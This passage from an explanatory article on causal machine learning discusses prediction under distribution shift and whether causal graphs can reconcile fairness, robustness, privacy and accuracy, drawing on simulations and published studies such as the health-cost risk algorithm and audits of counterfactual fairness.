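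With 50 new examples, the bound is about 0.04 for 8 candidates and 0.12 for 512, ignoring the constant. The size of the shift matters more than the number of candidates. In the skin-cancer example, the full model's error exceeds the stable-symptom model's by 5/6 when t = 3 but by only 1/12 when t = 1.5, so telling them apart takes about ten times as many examples when t = 1.5. Causal knowledge also reduces the number of new examples needed. With d features, learning from new examples alone takes about d/ε examples to come within ε of the best linear model. If one candidate is good enough and clearly better than the others, the number needed grows with d but does not depend on ε.

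Kostin and colleagues also prove a limit for two candidates. If n_Q is below a constant divided by Δ, any method of choosing between them will, in some situations, pick the worse one with at least some fixed probability. Methods that can build any predictor, instead of choosing one of the two, still can't reliably get their excess error below Δ/8. Whether the logarithm is necessary with many candidates remains open.

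In a simulation of the skin-cancer example, they ran the procedure with 4 or 8 new examples and three lists of candidate sets: the two chosen with full causal knowledge, the eight that passed invariance tests, and all sixteen. At small shifts, all three lists led to the full model. At large shifts, all three led to the model with the stable symptom, because the unstable models did so badly that a few examples were enough to rule them out. The shorter lists helped mainly at moderate shifts. So causal knowledge is most valuable under large shifts when there are no new labels, but a handful of labels can replace much of it.

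Kostin and colleagues' two tests on real data don't isolate the value of causal knowledge. The first used sensor recordings from a light tunnel, a physical device built so that experimenters can intervene on its parts. They trained on three environments, tested on an unseen intervention, and kept the feature sets that passed invariance tests as candidates. The second predicted the expression of one gene from nine others in human cells. Hidden confounding was so strong that no feature set passed the invariance test, so they used all 512 subsets of the nine genes. They present both experiments as support for the theory, but the gene test began with no causal knowledge, so any benefit there came from how the procedure chooses and combines models.

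### An experiment for one use

Whether causal features are worth using depends on the application, and a developer can test this. Suppose a hospital network wants to predict pneumonia at sites it has not yet joined. Before looking at any results, its staff would draw a causal graph and mark the mechanisms they expect to change, such as who gets a portable scan or how the laboratory calibrates its machines. They would then train models on four choices of features: the direct causes, everything except the effects they expect to shift, the sets that pass invariance tests, and all features. They would use the same learning algorithm and tuning effort for each choice, and no data from the test sites.

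The test sites must include some where the marked mechanisms changed. Salaudeen and Chiou's team suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Nastl and Hardt mention a change of hospital information system as a case where causal methods may help. The staff should report the error at each site separately. They should also repeat the comparison with 0, 10, 50 and 200 labelled patients from the new site, and add a model trained on those patients alone.

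Comparisons like this are scarce. For *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) screened 1,761 articles on clinical prediction and found only 18 that met their criteria for methods of building models that carry over to new populations. They call for comparing these methods on both simulated and real data.

If the model with all features predicts better than the restricted model at every site, including those where the marked mechanisms changed, the network has no predictive reason to restrict its features. If the full model is better on average but fails badly at one changed site, the choice depends on how harmful that failure would be and how likely such a change is at the next hospital. If the full model regains its advantage after 50 labelled patients, the network could use the restricted model for the first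 few weeks at each new site and then switch.

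## Whether one causal graph can reconcile fairness, robustness, privacy and accuracy

A hospital network that predicts well at new sites may also have to treat age groups fairly and protect patients' records. Each added requirement can make the predictions worse. In a 2026 position paper, Binkyte and colleagues argue that a causal graph can reduce these conflicts and sometimes remove them.

### Constraining paths instead of correlations

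Their argument starts by defining each goal as invariance under some set of changes. A model can improve its accuracy on the training data by using any correlation that helps prediction, but fairness, robustness and privacy each require it to ignore some of those correlations. A developer who doesn't know where the correlations come from can only apply each requirement to all of them alike. Enforcing demographic parity between age groups then suppresses everything related to age, including signs of real illness. Noise added for privacy blurs every feature, and it obscures the patterns of small groups first because fewer records support them.

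With a graph, the developer can apply each requirement to particular paths, for instance by blocking age's influence through insurance type while keeping its influence through laboratory results. The graph can also show that two requirements apply to the same path. If insurance type is both an unfair proxy for age and private information, removing it serves both fairness and privacy.

Binkyte and colleagues also propose a different target, interventional accuracy, which is performance after changes to the process that generates the data. A model can score higher on this measure by giving up a shortcut that fails elsewhere, but it still predicts less well for today's patients. So part of the reconciliation comes from changing the definition of accuracy. Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on how often harmful shifts occur, and there was little sign of them in Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks.

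### Why a causal model might leak less

In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a model tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. This is a serious matter if, say, everyone in the data has HIV. Attacks often exploit the fact that models make smaller errors on records they trained on. Differential privacy limits them by adding noise. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

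$$\Pr(M(d)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(M(d')\in S)$$

A smaller ε means stronger protection. Tople, Sharma and Nori (2019), in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, prove that, with the same noise, a model restricted to the outcome's direct causes has an ε no larger than that of a model using all features. With the standard type of noise, ε is the most that one record can change the model's parameters, divided by the scale of the noise. Suppose the noise scale is 0.02, and one record can shift the causal model by at most 0.01 and the model using all features by at most 0.03. Then ε is 0.5 for the causal model and 1.5 for the other, so one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.6 for the causal model and 4.5 for the other.

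The theorem assumes that the data include every direct cause and that these causes affect the outcome in the same way everywhere. The benefit was also narrower in experiments than the theorem might suggest. On simulated medical records, attacks on an ordinary neural network beat guessing when the dataset was small, but from about 10,000 records they were right only 50% of the time, the same as for the causal model. The network remained more vulnerable than the causal model only when the people outside the training data came from a different population. Attacks on the network then reached 80% accuracy, while attacks on the causal model fell to 50% as the data grew. Much of that 80% probably comes from recognising the population, and telling one hospital's patients from another's doesn't reveal which of the first hospital's patients were in the training data.

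Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models*, say that requiring all the stable features to be known in advance is unrealistic for most applications. They tested methods that try to learn such features from rotated pictures of digits and clothes. Models that had learned more about the object's shape were consistently harder to attack, but models that predicted better at new angles were not always harder to attack. The researchers could measure how much a model had learned about shape only because they had rotated the pictures themselves. They had no such measure for chest X-rays and drew no conclusion about stable features there.

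### The readmission simulation

Binkyte and colleagues illustrate their argument with invented patients, for whom a model predicts readmission to hospital within 30 days. The variables are age group (A, 0 or 1), hospital (E, numbered 0 to 2), a laboratory value (X₁), an image artifact such as a scanner's trace (X₂), insurance type (Z, 0 or 1) and readmission (Y). With the notation slightly simplified, the equations are

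$$X_1=0.8A+\varepsilon_1,\qquad X_2=a(E)+\varepsilon_2$$

$$Z=1\ \text{ if }\ 2.5A+b_Z+\varepsilon_Z>0$$

$$Y=1\ \text{ if }\ 1.5X_1+1.5Z+0.2A+p(E)+b_Y+\varepsilon_Y>0$$

The ε terms are noise and the b terms are constants. The artifact averages 0, 1.5 and 3 in the three hospitals, and their policies add 0.2, 0.8 and −0.3 to the readmission score. Binkyte and colleagues count the path from age through the laboratory value as legitimate. They count the direct effect of age and the path through insurance as unfair. Hospital policy affects readmission, whereas the artifact only indicates which hospital a patient attended.

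They drew 6,000 patients, trained on 70% of them, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. For robustness, they tested on hospital 2 after training without it. They compared five methods:

| Method | Inputs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Age, laboratory value, artifact, insurance | Ordinary logistic regression |
| Privacy | The same four | Adds random noise to every input |
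| Fairness | Laboratory value, artifact, insurance | Penalises a gap in average predictions between age groups |
| Partial implicit causal | Laboratory value, artifact, insurance | Redraws insurance as if the patient belonged to the other age group, and applies group DRO across hospitals |
| Explicit causal | Laboratory value, hospital | Uses the graph to drop age, insurance and the artifact |

The explicit method came first on four of the five measures:

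| Measure | What it records | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the model ranks a readmitted patient above one who was not | Explicit |
| Fairness | How little predictions change when the insurance entry changes | Explicit |
| Privacy | How poorly an attacker infers insurance from the prediction and laboratory value | Explicit |
| Explainability | Share of the variation in predictions that comes from the laboratory value and hospital | Explicit |
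| Robustness | Squared error of the predicted probabilities at the unseen hospital | Implicit |

The fairness method's penalty was a blunt constraint that pushed the weight on insurance almost to zero but also reduced the influence of the laboratory value. Much of the remaining variation in the method's predictions came from the artifact.

### What the scores depend on

The explicit method's lead on fairness and explainability follows from its choice of inputs. Changing the insurance entry can't affect a model that doesn't take it as an input, and a model that uses only the laboratory value and hospital must get a perfect score for relying on them. A useless model that used only the hospital would get the same two scores.

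Privacy works in a similar way. The attacker already has the laboratory value, and the hospital is unrelated to insurance, so the explicit model's predictions add nothing to what the attacker knows about insurance type. Whichever model is used, the attacker can still infer something about insurance type from the laboratory value, because it differs by age and therefore by insurance type.

The explicit method can beat the unrestricted one on accuracy for another reason, which is that only the explicit method has the hospital as an input. The others have to infer it from the artifact. Age and insurance both affect readmission, so with enough data, a model that had them as well as the laboratory value and hospital could not do worse than the explicit one. Binkyte and colleagues reply that the graph justifies including the hospital, since it shows that the hospital has a real effect on readmission.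 But a hospital identifier is an ordinary predictor, and an analyst without a graph might well use it too.

Including the hospital as an input helps much less at a site that was not in the training data. If the model treats the hospital as a number, it learns that the policy effect rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and predicts 1.4 at hospital 2, where the true value is −0.3. If it uses a separate indicator for each hospital, it has no data for hospital 2. The graph correctly shows that policy matters, but it doesn't specify the new hospital's policy.

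The implicit method also relied on what its designers knew, namely that insurance was a proxy and how its distribution differed by age. They added four synthetic hospitals in which the artifact varied, so the method trained on six hospitals while the others trained on two. Its lead on robustness is therefore partly a result of extra data, and generating that data required knowledge of the artifact.

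Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They used one graph, which they knew to be true, with one set of coefficients, and they call the result a proof of concept. They say that their explainability measure favours the causal model by design, and that fairness and privacy improve together because both depend on insurance. They also tested only one kind of privacy attack, which infers an attribute, so the simulation doesn't test Tople and colleagues' claim about membership.

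### What remains after dropping age and insurance

Dropping age and insurance also doesn't remove their influence from the predictions. The laboratory value is correlated with age, so the weight the explicit method fits for it absorbs part of the effects of the dropped variables.

A linear calculation on the readmission score shows how much. Binkyte and colleagues describe the noise in the laboratory value only as moderate, so the calculation assumes a variance of 1. It also assumes that 10% of group 0 and 90% of group 1 have insurance type 1. Group 1 can be the older patients.

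1. Add up the effects of age that the method is supposed to remove. The direct effect is 0.2 and the effect through insurance is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which makes 1.4.
2. Find how well the laboratory value stands in for age. The slope of age on the laboratory value is 0.8 × 0.25 / (0.8² × 0.25 + 1) ≈ 0.17, where 0.25 is the variance of age group.
3. Combine them. The fitted weight on the laboratory value is about 1.5 + 1.4 × 0.17 ≈ 1.74 instead of its true value, 1.5.

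The average predicted gap between the age groups is therefore 0.8 × 1.74 ≈ 1.39, of which the legitimate path accounts for only 1.2. About 14% of the unfair effect remains, and the fairness measure doesn't detect it. In this calculation, the remaining share equals the share of the variation in the laboratory value that is due to age, so it would be 39% if the noise had a variance of 0.25. Real medical records contain many features that together predict age well, so dropping the age column could leave most of the unfair effect in place.

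The implicit method has the same problem. If it adds one copy of each original patient with insurance redrawn, the same calculation gives a weight of about 0.27 on insurance and still gives 1.74 on the laboratory value.

*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) shows the same effect in models trained without the protected attribute and proposes alternatives meant to limit it. Pope and Sydnor's *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011) also aimed to eliminate proxy effects while keeping more accuracy than banning the contested variables would.

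Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, analyse a linear system much like this one and require the permitted paths to keep their true strength. Here, this would mean fitting a model with age and insurance included, keeping the weight of 1.5 on the laboratory value, and replacing age and insurance with their averages when making predictions. Compared with a model that uses each patient's age, this adds 0.49 to the mean squared error of the score, while the explicit method's refitted weight adds 0.42. The refitted model is more accurate because it recovers some of the influence it was meant to exclude.

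Plečko and Bareinboim use the graph to remove the effects of a protected attribute one path at a time, recording how much the error rises and how much the gap between groups shrinks. Because these changes can depend on the order of removal, they use Shapley values to average over the orders. In US census data on the salaries of government employees, removing the direct effect of sex reduced the gap most for each unit of added error. They conclude that, from a causal viewpoint, fairness and utility are "almost always in tension".

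There are exceptions to the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, prove that the best counterfactually fair predictor can also be the most accurate one in an unbiased population, if the protected attribute and outcome are linked only by how people entered the dataset and some further conditions hold. For example, race and finances might both affect who becomes a bank's customer, and the bank might have records only for its customers. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) discusses a related case, in which fairness seems to reduce accuracy because researchers measure accuracy against biased outcomes. Neither exception applies to the readmission simulation, where age affects readmission and the recorded outcomes are correct.

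Fairness also conflicts with robustness here. Readmission has four direct causes in the graph, and the method labelled causal drops two of them. The guarantees for causal predictors, including the privacy theorem, assume that the model can use all four. At a new hospital that treats only older patients, age and insurance would add 1.4 more to patients' scores than they add for younger patients. The explicit model trained on an even mix of ages, so it allows for only about 0.8 on average. Its scores would be 0.6 too low, and those of the version with the weight fixed at 1.5 would be 0.7 too low. A developer can see this conflict in the graph, but still has to decide whether the fairness rule is worth the missed readmissions.

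### Conflicts that no graph removes

Some conflicts would remain even if a model could separate good correlations from bad ones. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) recounts Cynthia Dwork's proof that no useful release of data can guarantee that nobody learns anything new about a person, because readers may combine the release with what they already know. If a study shows that a laboratory value predicts readmission, an employer who knows someone's value learns about their risk of readmission, even if that person was never in the study. The employer could make the same inference from a perfect causal model.

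Differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee, which concerns the effect of one person's record, but it can still conflict with fairness and accuracy. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) proves that, for a class of problems, combining strict privacy with high average accuracy makes a model less fair. Fairness can return under very strict privacy, but only with lower overall accuracy. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) shows that in some classification tasks, any successful learning algorithm must retain information about its training examples beyond the general pattern. The amount falls as the number of examples grows, so more data would reduce this memorization, but a causal graph would not.

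A fairness rule can conflict with accuracy even when privacy is not required. Equal opportunity is equalised odds applied only to people whose true outcome is favourable. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that, for some distributions, no predictor that satisfies equal opportunity exactly is more accurate than a trivial one. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some tensions may be unresolvable, including those between privacy and utility. They add that people who agree that an effect is causal can still disagree about whether a decision may use it.

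### Matching the method to the problem, and a harder test

Binkyte and colleagues recommend explicit methods where someone must judge which paths are acceptable and others need to inspect that judgement, as in high-stakes fairness decisions. They recommend implicit methods where the main problem is unstable correlations and nobody can draw the full graph, as with images or text. In their earlier paper, they suggest combining the two, for example by using automated searches for causal structure to inform explicit constraints. They expect foundation models to need such combinations, with broad implicit training and explicit constraints on a few behaviours.

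This division of labour is plausible, since data from varied hospitals can't show whether a causal path through insurance is acceptable. But the simulation is weak evidence for it, because the methods were given different information, and the explicit method was given correct causal assumptions.

A more informative test would withhold the true graph. The designers would write several simulators and give competing teams only the training records and a description of each variable. In one simulator, the artifact might partly reflect how ill the patient is. In another, unrecorded frailty might affect both the laboratory value and readmission. In a third, the private attribute and the unfair proxy might be different variables, so that deleting one would no longer serve both privacy and fairness. Every team would train on data from the same hospitals, with the hospital available as an input. Some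 teams would draw causal graphs, some would use methods that leave causal assumptions implicit, and some would train on all the variables.

Because the designers know the equations, they could compare the age gap in each model's predictions with the gap that the permitted path produces, which is 1.2 in the simulation above. This would reveal influence that other features had absorbed. They could also run attacks on membership and private attributes, and report accuracy separately for familiar and new hospitals.

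If teams with imperfect graphs still did better on several goals at once, that would support using graphs in practice. If only a team with the true graph did better, the advantage would come from knowledge that hospitals rarely have. After a success, the next step would be to build the real benchmarks that Nastl and Hardt ask for from the records of hospitals that had changed a known policy or replaced a scanner.

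## How far a wrong causal assumption changes the verdict

The designers of the readmission simulation wrote its equations themselves, so the explicit method could not start from a wrong graph. Hospitals, lenders and universities can start from a wrong graph, and the harm depends on where the mistake is in the graph and what people use the graph to decide.

### Two assumptions that nobody wrote down

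Large US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra help, such as dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, these scores cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the hospital's programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

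The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its users took as a measure of need. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on white patients who were equally ill. In the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, spending on Black patients also tended to go to more active interventions, such as emergency visits for diabetes complications. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

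Health systems also assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme. This is a causal claim, and even a perfect measure of illness would not establish it.

In the second case, a model that predicts which pneumonia patients will die learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) reports that doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and reach care sooner, and hospitals treat them aggressively, often in intensive care.

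Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die under this treatment, compared with 10% of other patients, but that 20% of those with asthma would die without it (the numbers are invented). A model trained on the records correctly predicts that patients with asthma die half as often as the others. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would expose patients with asthma to the 20% risk.

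| | Assumed graph | Actual graph |
|---|---|---|
| Health-care costs | race → illness → cost | race → illness → cost, and race → access to care → cost |
| Pneumonia | asthma → death | asthma → death, and asthma → faster and more intensive care → death |

In both cases, the missing path runs through the care patients received. Both models could predict their recorded outcomes well, so testing their accuracy would not have exposed the problem.

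Caruana (2017) points out that if the rules contained the asthma pattern, a neural network trained on the same records had probably learned it too. Developers could remove that pattern from the network, but not other harmful patterns that the rules had missed and nobody knew about. The network was the most accurate model, yet the team judged it too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. Training only on untreated cases, as in the child-welfare example, would not have helped, because hospitals leave few patients with asthma untreated and withholding care to collect the data would be unethical.

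### A correction that goes too far

A written graph lets people check for missing paths, but the graph can still be wrong. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* warns that a classifier designed to be fair under an assumed graph will be unfair in use if the world does not match the graph.

Suppose one group's average test score is 8 points below everyone else's. Unequal schooling causes 5 points of the gap, and a confounder the analyst has overlooked accounts for the other 3. The analyst attributes the whole gap to schooling and adds 8 points to every member's score.

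A member who scored 62 now has 70, but with equal schooling she would have scored 67. The correction gives every member 3 points too many. If the pass mark is 65, members who originally scored at least 57 but less than 60 pass only because of this error. Comparing the groups would not reveal the error, because their corrected averages are equal and so satisfy demographic parity for averages.

The wrong correction is still better than none if the aim is to undo the effect of schooling, since it leaves members 3 points from their fair score instead of 5. For a true effect of 5, any estimate between 0 and 10 reduces the error, while an estimate above 10 or with the wrong sign increases it. So a mistake about the direction of an effect is much more serious than a mistake about its size, which an analyst can often tolerate.

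### Testing a fair predictor against hidden confounding

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed a way to measure how unfair a predictor becomes if its graph leaves out hidden common causes. Their main example is the law-school survey. Let S be race, G a student's earlier grades and L the entrance-exam score:

$$G=f_G(S)+\varepsilon_G,\qquad L=f_L(S,G)+\varepsilon_L$$

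Model A, the analyst's guess, treats the two noise terms as independent. Model B allows them a correlation p, which could arise if, say, unmeasured motivation raises both grades and exam scores. The data can't determine p, so the analyst tries a range of values:

1. Fit model A, infer each student's noise terms and train a predictor of first-year grades on them.
2. Choose a value of p and fit model B.
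3. Use model B to compute the grades and exam score each student would have had as a member of another racial group.
4. Put those counterfactual values through model A's equations and the predictor.
5. Square the difference between each student's actual and counterfactual predictions, and average over all students.

If model A is right, the result is zero. In the test-score example, where the error is 3 points for everyone, the result would be 9. The analyst can also work backwards by finding the smallest correlation that causes an unacceptable amount of unfairness and asking experts whether a correlation of that size is plausible. With more than two features, setting every correlation to its maximum doesn't always give the worst result, so the method searches for the combination that does.

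Kilbertus and colleagues tested this on the law-school data and on a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service. The survey task was to predict health from satisfaction with job, manager and organisation, with race as the protected attribute. On both datasets, at every level of confounding, the counterfactually fair predictor had lower measured unfairness than two ordinary predictors, one of which left out race.

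This comparison is less reassuring than it looks. The figure for the ordinary predictors is the average squared difference between their predictions and the fair predictor's, so it counts every disagreement as unfairness, including those unrelated to race.

The kind of confounding matters too, as a linear example shows. Suppose the true equations are

$$G=-2S+\varepsilon_G,\qquad L=-S+0.5\,G+\varepsilon_L$$

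where both noise terms have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. A regression that ignores the correlation estimates L = G plus noise. It gets both coefficients wrong, since it finds no direct effect of S and doubles the effect of G. But the noise it infers for the exam score is L − G, which works out as ε_L − 0.5ε_G and does not depend on S. A predictor that uses the inferred noise is therefore still counterfactually fair.

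The two errors cancel, and the total effect of S on L is −2 in both versions. But the effect is divided wrongly between the paths, so an auditor would conclude that race has no direct effect on exam scores when the true direct effect is −1. Hidden common causes of the features, such as preparation at the invented university, can thus make a verdict about paths wrong even when the verdict about the total effect is right.

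Given this cancellation, much of the unfairness that Kilbertus and colleagues measured probably comes from imperfectly fitted curves. They suspect that a slightly misspecified model caused the jump at small correlations and that numerical instability caused the rise near the maximum. Their experiments also vary only the correlations between the features' noise terms, so this kind of analysis would miss a confounder of group and score, which caused the 3-point error in the test-score example.

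### People who never entered the data

The law-school survey covers only people who reached law school. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) argues that this kind of selection undermines most models used for counterfactual fairness. Those models assume that the noise terms are independent and that nothing confounds the protected attribute. Together, these assumptions imply that if the men in the data had been born female, their grades and exam scores would on average have matched those of the women in the data. Random assignment justifies this kind of claim in a clinical trial. In law-school data, the claim requires that the men would also have gone to college, taken the entrance exam and applied if they had been women, which hardly anyone would believe of the 1950s.

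Even if sex is as good as random at birth, it may be related to ability among applicants, because both affect whether someone applies. This makes application a collider, as department was in the version of the university example with hidden preparation.

Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a disability that halves the hours a person can study. Someone who reaches law school despite it is probably exceptional. A model fitted to applicants would undervalue such people, because it would predict that without the disability they would resemble average applicants.

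They also derive a test that can refute the whole class of models. Suppose 10% of women and 20% of men in a population appear in a dataset. If a model in the class has the right counterfactuals, women with any given set of features would have been twice as likely to appear as men. No probability can exceed 100%, so no kind of woman can have more than a 50% chance of appearing. The class fails if, for some features x,

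$$\Pr(\text{included}\mid x,\text{woman})>\frac{\Pr(\text{included}\mid\text{woman})}{\Pr(\text{included}\mid\text{man})}$$

The Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting income, comes from the 1994 US census. Fixed rules decided who went into the dataset, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year, so every woman in the census who met them had a 100% chance of inclusion. The right-hand side for Adult is about 0.475, so no model in the class can have the right counterfactuals. Nabi and Shpitser's *Fair Inference on Outcomes* and Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* both report experiments on Adult that rely on this class of models to separate the paths.

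A dataset that passes the test may still have the problem. The test also assumes that the attribute is as good as random in the general population. Fawkes and colleagues accept this assumption for sex at birth but reject it for race, because a child's race is correlated with the family's circumstances. If the model is wrong in this way, a predictor that is counterfactually fair under it still satisfies demographic parity among the people in the data, but Fawkes and colleagues argue that it has no further causal meaning.

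### One dataset, several graphs

An organisation without a trusted expert might get its causal graph from a discovery algorithm, which searches for graphs that fit the data. In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) ran several such algorithms on the same records and compared the resulting verdicts. PC and FCI rely on tests of independence, GES looks for the graph that scores best on fit and simplicity, and SBCN was designed for studying discrimination. Some of these algorithms leave links without a direction, so the researchers tried every direction that fitted the rest of the graph.

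The two datasets were Adult and COMPAS, which covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, and records whether they committed a violent crime within two years. The table gives effects in percentage points, and a positive number means a disadvantage for non-white defendants or for women. "Suspect" paths run through variables that the researchers treated as proxies, but not through those they treated as legitimate explanations, such as prior convictions or education.

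| Effect | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, total effect of race | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| COMPAS, suspect paths through age and sex | −6.4 | 9.6 |
| Adult, total effect of sex (GES only) | 15.7 | 19.6 |
| Adult, suspect paths through age and marital status | −0.3 | 18.4 |

Every estimate of a total effect had the same sign, so all the algorithms showed an overall disadvantage, but they produced different accounts of how it arose. In COMPAS, PC and FCI found a direct arrow from race to reoffending, while GES and SBCN did not. Reversing only the arrow between race and age changed the effect through suspect paths from 9.6 points against non-white defendants to 6.4 points in their favour.

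One arrow can matter this much because it determines which comparison to make. At the invented university, treating department as a cause of sex instead of a mediator would change the total effect of sex from 24 points to zero. In COMPAS, an arrow between race and age isn't believable in either direction, because neither causes the other. The two are more likely correlated because of who gets arrested, which is another case of selection and can't be fixed by reversing the arrow.

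In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) used four algorithms to produce causal graphs from the records of 299 heart-failure patients, and compared these with a graph they drew with a medical expert. The expert's graph had 27 connections between variables, of which each algorithm found between 6 and 10. Using the expert's graph, they estimated the direct effect of gender on death at −6.9 percentage points and the indirect effect at −4.5. Using the graph from the FCI algorithm, they estimated these effects at +3.2 and +5.0.

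These changes of sign are weak evidence because the estimates are so noisy. Under the expert's graph, both had standard deviations above 39 points. The standard deviations under the FCI graph were below 10 points, but this does not make that graph more trustworthy. It kept only one mediator, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, and a simpler graph can give steadier estimates of the wrong quantity. The expert's graph is also a doubtful standard, because it came from one person and the medical literature, and it contains cycles, which a causal graph can't have.

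*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) measured how often graphs from three algorithms generated realistic data. One of the three, GES, did best on a bank's records and worst on a set of student records, so choosing one good algorithm in advance would not solve the problem.

### Fairness measures when the records are flawed

Errors about causes also affect the ordinary statistical criteria. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, calculated how far a measured fairness gap could be from the true one under three kinds of bias:

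| Bias | Example | What the auditor varies |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy label | An employer wants good workers but records performance reviews, which may be discriminatory | Share of people whose recorded outcome differs from the intended one |
| Selection | A bank knows about repayment only for people to whom it lent | Share of the population missing from the data |
| Extra-classificatory policy | A bank sets interest rates, which affect whether people repay | Average effect of the policy on the outcome |

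The health-cost algorithm has proxy-label bias, and the pneumonia model resembles the third kind, because the hospital's treatment changed the outcome. Every benchmark dataset that corresponds to a real decision was judged to have at least one of these biases, and about 60% were judged to have all three.

Their method assumes that the auditor can see only the protected attribute, the outcome and the prediction, each with a limited number of possible values. It finds the bounds as follows:

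1. Draw a causal graph that includes the bias, for example with separate variables for the true outcome and the recorded one.
2. Replace the features that the auditor can't see with unobserved noise, keeping the causal relations among the remaining variables.
3. List the ways each variable could respond to its causes. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no cause has four: always yes, always no, copy the cause or reverse it. A causal model is then just a set of probabilities over a finite list of such responses.
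4. Search for the probabilities that make the fairness gap as small and as large as possible, while matching the data and keeping the bias within the chosen limit.

The solver divides the possible probabilities into regions and discards those that can't contain the answer. If it stops early, the bounds are wider than necessary but still valid.

Suppose a model flags 100 of the 500 patients in each of two groups for extra care. According to the records, 80 of the flagged patients and 80 of the others in each group returned to hospital, so the gap between the groups is zero on every criterion. Now suppose that up to 50 of the 1,000 readmission records (5%) are wrong.

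| Criterion | What must be equal | Recorded gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of patients flagged | 0 | 0 |
| False-negative parity | Share of readmitted patients whom the model missed | 0 | 23 points |
| Positive predictive parity | Share of flagged patients who were readmitted | 0 | 50 points |

In the worst case, all 50 errors are flagged patients in one group who were recorded as readmitted but weren't. Then only 30 of that group's 100 flagged patients were actually readmitted, compared with 80 in the other group. The model also missed 73% of readmitted patients in the first group (80 of 110) and 50% in the second (80 of 160). Demographic parity doesn't use the outcome, so errors in the outcome can't affect it.

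Fawkes and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on each of 14 datasets and found a similar order. Demographic parity was the most robust on average. Parity of false-positive and false-negative rates was more fragile, and equalised odds was more fragile still, because its measured value is the larger of the gaps in those two rates. The predictive parity criteria were the least robust. This order did not hold on every dataset. For example, false-negative parity was among the least robust criteria on the German credit, law-school and student data.

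Combining biases can make a measurement useless. For a classifier trained to satisfy equalised odds on Adult, the possible gap reached its maximum when up to 5% of labels could be wrong and up to 5% of people could be missing from the data. This is a worst case, so the true gap may be much smaller. Demographic parity is unaffected by wrong labels, but only because it ignores whether people needed the help, so robustness isn't a sufficient reason to choose it.

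Further assumptions can narrow the bounds, sometimes to a single figure. In COMPAS, the recorded outcome misses undetected offences. If every recorded offence is real and, within each group, detection doesn't depend on the features the model uses, then the people caught are a random sample of those who reoffended. The false-negative rate in the records then equals the true one, however many offences went undetected. This exact figure depends on assuming that the causal graph has no arrow from the features to detection. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely and the model uses neighbourhood, the figure is wrong. Fawkes and colleagues advise auditors to start with few assumptions, so they can see which later ones produce the result.

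### Ways to limit the damage

Bounds keep an analyst from claiming more than the data support, but they can be too wide to support a conclusion. The bounds that Bhadane and colleagues derived for the Berkeley admissions data are consistent with both a fair and an unfair process.

Another option is to plan for several graphs at once, as Li and colleagues do when advising loan applicants. In the test-score example, an analyst who can't choose between effects of 5 and 8 points could correct by 6.5 and be at most 1.5 points off under either graph. But if a third graph implied that the group's scores were 2 points too high, any upward correction would increase the error under that graph, and any downward correction would increase it under the other two.

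*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) tests predictors that need only a class of possible causal graphs. In simulations with 10 variables and a class learned from data by GES, the strictest of these predictors had an average unfairness of 0.079, compared with 0.264 for a model with all the features and 0.203 for one that left out only the protected attribute. A predictor given the true graph scored zero, so using the learned class removed most but not all of the unfairness, though results varied widely between simulations.

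An analyst can also look for evidence that would refute a graph. A graph with no arrow from sex to admission and no hidden common causes implies that each department admits men and women at equal rates. If department A admitted 60% of men and 40% of women over many years, that graph would be wrong. The inclusion test that ruled out a class of models for Adult works the same way, using data on who is missing. A wrong graph can still pass such tests, as the hidden preparation at the invented university showed.

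### An imperfect graph or none

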